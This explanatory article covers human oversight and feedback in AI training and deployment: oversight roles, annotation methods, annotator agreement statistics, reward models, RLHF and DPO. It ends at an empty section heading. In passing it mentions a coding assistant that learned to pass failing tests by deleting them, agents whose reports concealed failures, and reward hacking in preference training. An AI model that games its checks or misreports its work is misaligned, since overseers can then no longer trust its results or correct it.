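# Human-in-the-loop feedback in AI development: how people oversee training and monitor deployed models

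## What is a human in the loop, and where in a model's life do people come in?

A "human in the loop" is a person whose judgment or approval is a required step in an automated system's training or operation. In artificial intelligence, the phrase covers very different jobs. A contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers is in the loop, and so is a programmer who has to press a key before a coding assistant may delete a file. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so models learn what one is partly from human judgments, and people are still needed to catch the mistakes that finished systems make. Most of the hard questions about human review arise because current systems produce far more text, code and actions than anyone can check.

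People also use the phrase loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) object that computer scientists use the same words for an annotator (a person paid to produce, label, compare or correct material for a model) and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the phrase mostly makes AI decision systems seem safe, much as greenwashing makes a firm seem concerned about the environment.

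### In, on and over the loop

When an email program drafts a reply and waits for the user to press send, the user is in the loop. A driver using cruise control is on the loop, because the car holds its speed without her but she can brake at any time. A family that sets the thermostat to 19 degrees in October and checks the gas bill in January is over the loop, because they choose the goal and check the total but don't decide each time the boiler fires.

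Baum and Laux distinguish the first two by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person was in the loop, a position they call a gate. If the output takes effect anyway, though the person could have stopped or changed it, the person was on the loop, which they call a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen. A box with the question "Proceed?" is a gate, but one with the notice "Proceeding in ten seconds unless you cancel" is a switch, because the action goes ahead even if the user is away.

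"Over the loop" is less clearly defined. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define it as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. It is close to the European Union's older term "human in command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines as keeping people the ultimate authority over a system. Baum and Laux don't name it separately but treat it as being on the loop at a distance, where people either set limits before the system runs or review its logs afterwards and adjust what it does next. Neither approach can undo a decision the system has already carried out.

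One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes because the car waits for her to confirm them. She is on the loop for routing because the car picks its own route around traffic but she can override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, but she still has some control over it if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. So it makes little sense to ask whether a product "has a human in the loop" without saying for which decision.

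According to Darapaneni and colleagues, having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest approach, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results scales best but catches harm to individuals late. They recommend combining all three according to the stakes, with individual approval only for the decisions that could do the most damage.

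### Where the phrase came from

The oldest tradition behind the phrase is the control of aircraft and industrial plants. Engineers call it supervisory control when a computer runs the process and a person programs it, watches it and occasionally steps in. In one form, the process keeps running while an operator checks on it. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction alone, reports back and waits for the next, as coding assistants often do. The first serious worry about the role also came from this tradition. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when necessary.

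Weapons raised the question of authorisation, or whether a machine may fire at a target that no person has chosen. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the American directive on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and a commentary in War on the Rocks calls the omission of those words intentional. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drone, whose operator could be described as in the loop or on it, depending on policy rather than hardware. Its maker, Anduril, markets it with an operator "on the loop" because it can run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive has said that an operator still makes the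 final call to engage. Policy can also change. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American planners revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now expect AI to start actions while people monitor, whereas at present a person starts them.

In machine learning, the person is a teacher rather than a safeguard, and her answers become the system's training data. For example, a program that is learning to sort images can select the ones it is least certain about for an annotator to label, which gets more from an hour of human work than labelling images at random.

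Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that the user of an AI agent now has all of these roles. While doing her own work, she has to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as an officer does. Developers may also use her clicks to train the next model.

### How a model is made, and who touches it

People are involved well before that user is. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop across a system's whole life, from requirements and design to operations and governance. A definition this broad risks being too vague to be useful, so it helps to follow one product. Suppose a company sets out to build a coding assistant.

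A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the computer goes through an enormous amount of text and code, compares each prediction with what actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Nobody reads all that text, so annotators label a sample of files as useful or junk, and engineers train a filter on those labels to sort the rest. The annotators are in the loop because the filter can't exist without their labels. Engineers also monitor the run's error curve, perhaps for weeks, and can halt the run, a role called being "on the loop."

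The pretrained model can continue a piece of code, but it is poor at following requests. So the company has programmers write example requests with good responses, which senior colleagues inspect and correct. It then fine-tunes the model on these examples, adjusting the weights to make the model more likely to give similar answers.

An ordinary program wrapped around the model turns it into an agent. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one ("run the tests"), the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next request from there. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The sequence of steps, including the tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory. An agent's user may have two hundred steps to check, some of which have already changed files on her disk, rather than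 the single answer a chatbot gives.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, much of the score can come from automatic tests. Tests can't measure whether a change is readable or an explanation is honest, so annotators *compare* pairs of outputs and pick the better one. The company uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including the millions that annotators never see. Training with the reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers also *inspect* a sample of trajectories. They might find that the assistant has learned to pass a failing test by deleting it, a problem they couldn't have detected from its rising score.

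Before release, testers try to make the assistant misbehave. A manager reads their results and either approves the launch or holds it back. She makes this decision once, and it applies to every user.

After release, thousands of developers use the assistant in a single afternoon. One asks it to tidy up a project. Before it removes a folder, it shows her an approval prompt, where she *approves* or rejects the action. At the company, an automated monitor, often itself a model, reads trajectories and flags a few, which an analyst *inspects*. A product manager, who is over the loop, *monitors* weekly totals of complaints and rejected actions and may never look at any code the assistant wrote.

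### Feedback and oversight

These jobs serve two purposes, which people often confuse. Feedback changes what the model will do next time, while oversight stops or corrects what it is doing now. An annotator who compares two outputs from a training exercise gives feedback, but there is no live action to stop. A developer who presses stop during a runaway deletion saves her files, but this doesn't change the model's weights, so it may try the same thing on someone else's machine.

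In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call both oversight but place them in different layers. In real-time oversight, people halt or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, they review behaviour across many cases, which leads to retraining or redesign. The timing matters more than the vocabulary, because a company can be excellent at collecting feedback and have no means of stopping a bad action in progress.

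One act can do both. Say the developer rejects the command to remove the folder. The command doesn't run, and that is oversight, complete in itself. If the company also records the rejection and trains on it, a later version becomes less likely to propose such commands, and the same click has become feedback. (There is a middle case. She may type a reason, and the assistant then takes another route for the rest of the session because the reason is now part of the text it works from. The weights haven't changed.)

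Her reason for rejecting the action doesn't matter for oversight, since the folder survives whether she saw the danger or was only in a hurry. But the reason is most of the value of feedback, and a bare rejection doesn't record it. Approvals also serve as both oversight and feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as proof of success, the clicks of tired users will train agents towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a possible loop and haven't measured it in a deployed agent, but it could happen without anyone intending it.

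### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer, human or automated, can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the reviewer lets through. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a week and 20 of them are harmful:

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
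|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. A reviewer who allowed everything without looking would be right 98% of the time but would have a miss rate of 100%.

About three in four of the blocked actions in the first column (49 of 64) were harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 5%, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. The proportion gets worse when harm is rarer. If 2 in 1,000 actions were harmful and the two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would block around 50 harmless actions and catch one or two harmful ones. A person who works through a queue like that quickly and reasonably learns that the next item is almost certainly harmless.

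### What makes the role real

The rates above apply only if someone is actually reviewing. A person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging, is in the loop but protects nobody. Baum and Laux go further and hold that a required approver is, in that role, part of the process rather than an overseer of it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. This seems too strict for coding agents, where the approval prompt is often the user's best chance to stop something, but it does draw attention to what the person can do once the prompt appears.

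The developer needs more than the agent's own summary, which is weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents whose reports concealed failures, and they argue that having a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can see into the process independently. Here, the developer needs to see the exact command and the list of files it would remove.

Time is easier to check because it can be calculated. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender's agent that sends about 300 proposals a day to one human reviewer. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds per proposal to decide whether to freeze someone's account.

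Competence means knowing enough about the task to recognise a wrong answer that looks right. A good programmer can lack it in a language she has never used, where she is also most likely to want the assistant's help. Darapaneni and colleagues propose training reviewers on cases already known to be wrong, so that they have at least seen some errors before.

The person in the loop also needs authority, which means a stop button that works and an employer who won't punish her for using it. Darapaneni and colleagues consider a reviewer who is judged on cases cleared per hour, so that overrides count against her and approvals don't. Gaube and colleagues describe how people in this position end up responsible for preventing harm without any real power to prevent it.

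## How are human judgments collected, and how reliable are they?

Annotators seldom have a say over the finished product, but their judgments shape the model's weights. A habit shared by a few dozen annotators can therefore show up in answers to millions of users. How much a company learns from an hour of their time depends on the task it gives them.

### Six kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The annotator can write a good answer herself. This is called a demonstration, and it gives the model a complete example to imitate. But it is slow to produce, and it can't be better than what she can write.

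Choosing between two of the model's answers, known as a preference comparison, takes less time, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and it doesn't record her reason. Ranking several answers at once gets more out of the same reading. An order of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, although it is worth only about 18 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. (If A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to ask about A and C.)

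Unlike a simple choice between two answers, a rating, say from 1 to 7, records how strongly a person feels. It can show that both answers are terrible or that one is only slightly better. But a rating takes more thought than a comparison, and people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 5 to an answer that another would give a 7.

If the third step of the model's answer is to pour on boiling water, which can shrink wool, the annotator can change "boiling" to "cold". This takes little effort when the rest of the answer is good, and it shows both where the mistake is and what should replace it. She can instead mark each step right or wrong, which suits mathematics and other long reasoning. A long solution may take her a while because she has to follow every line, but developers learn where the reasoning first failed and can spot answers that were right by luck.

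The last kind is a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring any answer to the question, such as "tells the user to blot, not rub" and "warns against hot water". 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya (a pseudonym), an out-of-work content marketer. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, then ideal answers, then exhaustive lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. That time is easier to justify because a rubric can score any number of later answers. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. An answer that recommends bleach, which ruins wool, could get full marks under a rubric that doesn't mention bleach.

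The same feature explains why rubrics have become a large business. Code can be checked with automatic tests, but no such tests exist for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

### How OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered the data for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow requests. The model is long obsolete, but current projects still follow recognisably similar stages.

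Contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT because people weren't yet sending GPT-3 many instructions. Later prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on a test page after being notified that OpenAI could train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal details out of the training set. Such decisions determine what annotators judge. Over 96% of the material was in English, so the project collected very few judgments about text in other languages.

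The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained how to trade these off. The team kept revising them. It dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violence. Contractors prioritised helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished models.

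OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write replies to sensitive prompts. It looked for about 75% agreement with its own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

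For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for specific faults, and then ranked the outputs from best to worst. The dataset contained demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and rankings for about 33,000. To save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, so nobody could tell whether a second person would have agreed with them.

When contractors judged the same items, those who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group that never took the screening test agreed 77% of the time. So the screening doesn't seem to have made people more consistent. It may have made the team better at noticing sensitive content, which a general agreement rate wouldn't measure.

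### Checking the annotators

A common check on annotators is the gold question, whose answer the organisers already know. For *HPSv3* (2025), a large set of human preferences between images, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs. Candidates then had to match the reference answer on at least 16 out of 20 pairs, which someone guessing at random would do about once in 170 attempts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no true answer to test against. A candidate's score on gold questions about images therefore depends partly on sharing the artists' taste, as well as on paying attention.

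Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) avoided this problem in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by occasionally replacing one of two answers with an answer to a completely different prompt. Annotators marked the misplaced answer down more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers.

Another option is to ask several people about the same item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority view should have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that they tended to disagree with the researchers on the same summaries, in which case adding more labellers helps less and less. These disagreements weren't necessarily mistakes by the labellers, since the researchers agreed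 with one another only 73% of the time.

When labels conflict, a senior reviewer can decide the case (adjudication), but many projects discard the item instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025), labelled by a small group of PhD students, dropped 15% of its samples because the students couldn't agree on a winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any that an annotator couldn't decide. Discarding these items makes the data cleaner, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of the questions on which people disagree.

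### From crowd workers to specialists

As models improved, more of the useful judgments required specialist knowledge. Almost anyone can tell which of two replies is more polite, but far fewer people can tell which of two drug doses is dangerous. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of comparisons, specialists annotated the samples on science and mathematics (12% of the total), code (22%) and languages other than English (20%).

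Brokers now recruit these specialists in large numbers. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the start-up Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour. The Swedish business report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, describes the job as writing clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correcting its answer.

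Dagens PS's pay figures come from Mercor, which reports its own average pay as $111 an hour and pay for simple annotation as $12 to $25. At those rates, an hour of expert work costs as much as four to nine hours of simple annotation, so second opinions are most expensive on questions where a layperson can't check the first one.

Specialists can also pick up habits from the firms that employ them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual part, more often called it slightly better. The paper suggests that the firms may have trained their annotators differently, but the languages also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A reward model trained on the whole dataset could learn to score answers in other languages as closer in quality than English ones only because different firms hired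 the annotators.

### Agreement beyond chance

An agreement rate of 73% sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 73 of 100 comparisons, and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and the second another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

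The correction for chance matters more when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for harmful content, each flags ten, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. By kappa, their 90% agreement is slightly worse than the other pair's 73%, because each annotator flagged only five of the ten answers the other flagged.

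*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used paid labellers to pick the best of four texts. The researchers made the same choice as the labellers 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% of the time for summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Assuming the four options were equally popular, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.17 for sentiment and 0.28 for summaries.

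Newer projects report higher agreement between annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of more than 0.8 in every part of the dataset. *Omni-Reward* reports 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of annotators. Some of the increase since 2019 is probably progress, but the tasks and measures also differ.

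### When annotators agree and are wrong

Kappa can't show whether the annotators are right. If the same confident mistake takes in both of them, they agree perfectly.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone affects how well people spot errors. They instructed several models to write either cautiously or with great authority, then had crowd workers, who weren't told about the instructions, mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with the researchers, the crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their own labels aren't a neutral standard,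 but their bias alone seems unlikely to explain why the two groups' results differed in opposite directions.

Other annotators gave the same kind of answers a single score for overall quality. Refusing the request lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This may be because people take shortcuts, since noticing an answer's tone takes less effort than looking up a date. Even annotators who were looking specifically for errors were influenced by their general impression of an answer. They marked the misplaced answers as less factual as well as less relevant, although the facts were no worse than before.

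The length of an answer also has some effect on its rating. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people. Longer answers and numbered lists scored higher, and refusals scored lower. Together, the style features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. But they had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying people, so the effect could well be larger when answers run to several pages.

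### When annotators disagree and nobody is wrong

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM mainly to find out how much judgments of models depend on who is asked. Their participants, born in 75 countries and paid £9 an hour, talked to the models about subjects they chose themselves, and many of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversies. The models' ranking changed with the raters. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others.

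They also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. Groups of a hundred white Americans tended to choose models that suited the whole population, on average, at least as well as those chosen by a representative sample of the same size, but these models left non-white Americans worse off.

Majority voting discards this information. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A, the recorded label is "A", the same as if 98 had preferred it. The label also doesn't show who the other 40 were. If the question is whether a joke demeans a religious minority, and the 40 include nearly every annotator from that minority, the vote discards the judgments of the people best placed to answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that developers may want to give the affected group more weight in such cases.

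*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether a majority vote is appropriate depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to apply the company's policy to cases its designers don't have time to judge, a label that departs from the policy is a mistake, and gold questions written by the designers are a fair test. If they are providing evidence about a fact, expertise matters and agreement is a good sign. If they are providing evidence about what a community finds offensive, the result is the percentage who give each answer, which a majority vote would discard. If a company gives a representative group of annotators real authority to decide how the system behaves, it can't overrule them merely because it dislikes the result.

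Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each in the way that suits it. That seems logically right to me, but expensive, because a company would need doctors for one question and a random sample of the public for the next.

Annotators sometimes disagree with themselves in ways that reflect neither error nor values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange of greetings three times ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, an annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. When the same PRISM participant rated two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more about 20% of the time.

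Ghafouri and colleagues draw their explanation from survey research. People answer questions even when they have no opinion, and when a topic is unfamiliar, they form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Some of the variety in PRISM must therefore be noise, and the results for its smaller regional groups deserve the most caution.

Inconsistent annotators also skew the results. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These findings don't prove that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has no room to contradict herself by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators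 would produce a better reward model.

A simple precaution is to show each annotator a few items twice. If an annotator answers differently the second time, her disagreement with others is weak evidence that their values differ. Repeating items won't reveal when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both can answer consistently. To find such differences, researchers have to ask annotators what they thought the question meant, and then rewrite it.

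### Choosing what to label

Labels cost money, so it is worth choosing carefully which items annotators see. In active learning, the model being trained helps choose them, as the image-sorting program did in the earlier example. The most common form, uncertainty sampling, picks the items for which the model's predicted probabilities are closest to even.

To see why this saves labels, imagine a company has sorted 1,000 messages from mildest to rudest and wants to find the point where people start to call them abusive. Asking about the middle message rules out half of them, whatever the answer. Ten questions chosen this way find the point, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Asking about ten random messages would typically leave more than a hundred in doubt. Preference comparisons also yield more information when the answer is harder to predict. If a reward model correctly gives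 answer A a 99% chance of winning, asking a person yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the chance is 50%.

A prediction of 50% can mean two things. The model may have had too few similar examples, in which case another label helps. Or people may disagree, or the two answers may be practically the same, in which case the prediction will still be near 50% after a hundred more labels. An exchange of greetings, for example, can get a prediction near 50% even though labeling it adds no useful information.

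Labels are also least reliable when the options are close. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model. In the search through 1,000 messages, one wrong answer at the start means that every later question is about the wrong half of the messages.

A partial remedy is to train several reward models on the same labels and compare their predictions. If they all give the first response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, people would probably split about evenly between the two. If one model predicts 10% and another 90%, the existing labels aren't enough to tell which response people prefer, and a new label is worth collecting. Labeling some randomly chosen items also helps developers measure how the model does on ordinary cases.

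### Deadlines, pay and borrowed answers

Labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so reading carefully did not reduce their pay. Current contracts can work differently. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task, and who was not paid for tasks that ran over. Under those terms, an annotator who stops to check a fact may go unpaid, and Hosking and colleagues found that people already did badly at checking facts.

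Unstable work is another likely problem. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. Her next offer came on a Sunday, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Her work included judging whether a chatbot had used the right tone with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English. These are individual accounts and don't measure the effect on label quality. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a small, steady team with a shared chat room.

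Hurried workers can also save time by asking a chatbot. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them doing it. Her statement doesn't show how common the practice is.

Annotators who use a model aren't always cheating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports letting annotators consult search engines and leading language models, which is sensible when they are judging whether a claim is true. It is harder to defend when they are judging which answer they prefer, because the company is paying for a human opinion and may get the model's instead. The usual checks are poor at detecting this. A good chatbot will pass many gold questions, and two annotators who paste in the same chatbot's verdict will have a high kappa.

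## How does a human judgment change a model?

Developers turn each annotator's judgment into a number, and a computer adjusts the model's weights to raise or lower that number. When an annotator writes a demonstration, the number measures how likely the model was to write the same text. When an annotator compares two responses, it measures how well the responses' scores predicted which one the annotator chose, and developers later train the model to write responses that score highly. Most projects use demonstrations first and then comparisons.

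### Copying good answers

Developers call training on demonstrations supervised fine-tuning. Suppose an annotator has answered the question about red wine on a wool carpet, and her answer begins "Blot the stain". Given the question, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come first. If it gives "Blot" 5%, the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, the loss is about 0.7. The computer calculates the loss for every later word in the same way. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining and differs only in using text that somebody wrote for the purpose.

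For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on about 13,000 demonstrations, going through the set 16 times. After one pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't trained on, which would normally be a reason to stop. They kept going because more passes improved its ratings from people. Predicting an annotator's exact words and writing answers that people like seem to be somewhat different skills.

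The loss helps explain this. "Dab the stain" would be as good as "Blot the stain", but training makes it less likely because the annotator didn't write it. Training also makes "Scrub the stain" less likely. The demonstration doesn't show that scrubbing is worse than dabbing, but a comparison between the two answers would.

### Turning choices into scores

In RLHF, developers sample several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and annotators compare the answers. The developers then train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a whole answer instead of a probability for each possible next word.

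No annotator ever supplies that number, so the developers have to infer it from choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

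Say the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, which predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose A. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to her actual choice:

- If she chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31.
- If she chose B, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31.

Training widens the gap between the scores if the annotator chooses A and narrows it if she chooses B. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the option she *didn't* choose, which is 0.27 if she chose A and 0.73 if she chose B, so the less expected choice, B, moves the scores nearly three times as far. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the pushes cancel out (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The reward model can therefore represent how divided people were, unless someone has already reduced their votes to a majority label.

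The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them the same. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. Rankings were harder to train on, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons. When the team shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together, which also saved computing time.

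The researchers then checked whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models were already close to the best accuracy anyone could expect on answers of this kind.

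### Training against the scores

People take no direct part in the next stage, reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Training makes an answer's words more likely if the answer scores better than expected, and less likely if it scores worse. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the model.

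The training tries to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The average reward is the mean score of the answers the model writes. Training the model to maximise only this average would favour whatever text scores highest, however strange.

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from where it started. To estimate it, developers take answers the trained model has written and divide each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model. They take the logarithm of each ratio and average the results. If the starting model writes an answer 1% of the time and the trained model writes it 20% of the time, the logarithm is ln(20), or about 3. With β set to 0.1, the penalty for that answer is about 0.3 points, which its score has to make up for. A larger β keeps the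 model closer to its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it trained on, so its scores become less reliable as the model being trained moves away from them. Without the penalty, the model being trained might also settle on one high-scoring answer instead of giving varied ones.

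RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This recovered much of the loss without reducing how much labellers liked the answers.

### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because it involves training several models and generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by solving the objective above on paper. For any reward r, the model that maximises it gives each answer this probability:

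new probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation can also run backwards, from the probabilities to the reward:

r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β × ln(Z)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the *difference* between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels out. This leaves a prediction that depends only on the language model and its starting version:

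P(chosen answer preferred) = sigmoid(β × [ln(new/starting probability of chosen) − ln(new/starting probability of rejected)])

The loss is again −ln of this probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer about 55 times as likely as it was (ln 55 ≈ 4) and the rejected one about 1/400 as likely (ln 1/400 ≈ −6). The difference between the two logarithms is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1, so the prediction is 73%, as in the earlier example. The ratios are large because they apply to whole answers. In an answer of 200 tokens, making each token 2% more likely makes the whole answer about 55 times as likely.

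With DPO, developers can train on pairs of answers almost as simply as on demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Their largest model had only 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), which is small by today's standards. They also tried a simpler loss that raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one with the same strength for every pair, but the model degenerated. DPO avoids this by adjusting the model more on pairs that it still ranks in the wrong order.

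DPO still depends on the same human choices, including the mistaken ones. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so nobody judges the answers the model starts to write during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that methods in this family can overoptimise before finishing one pass through the data.

### What the early experiments achieved

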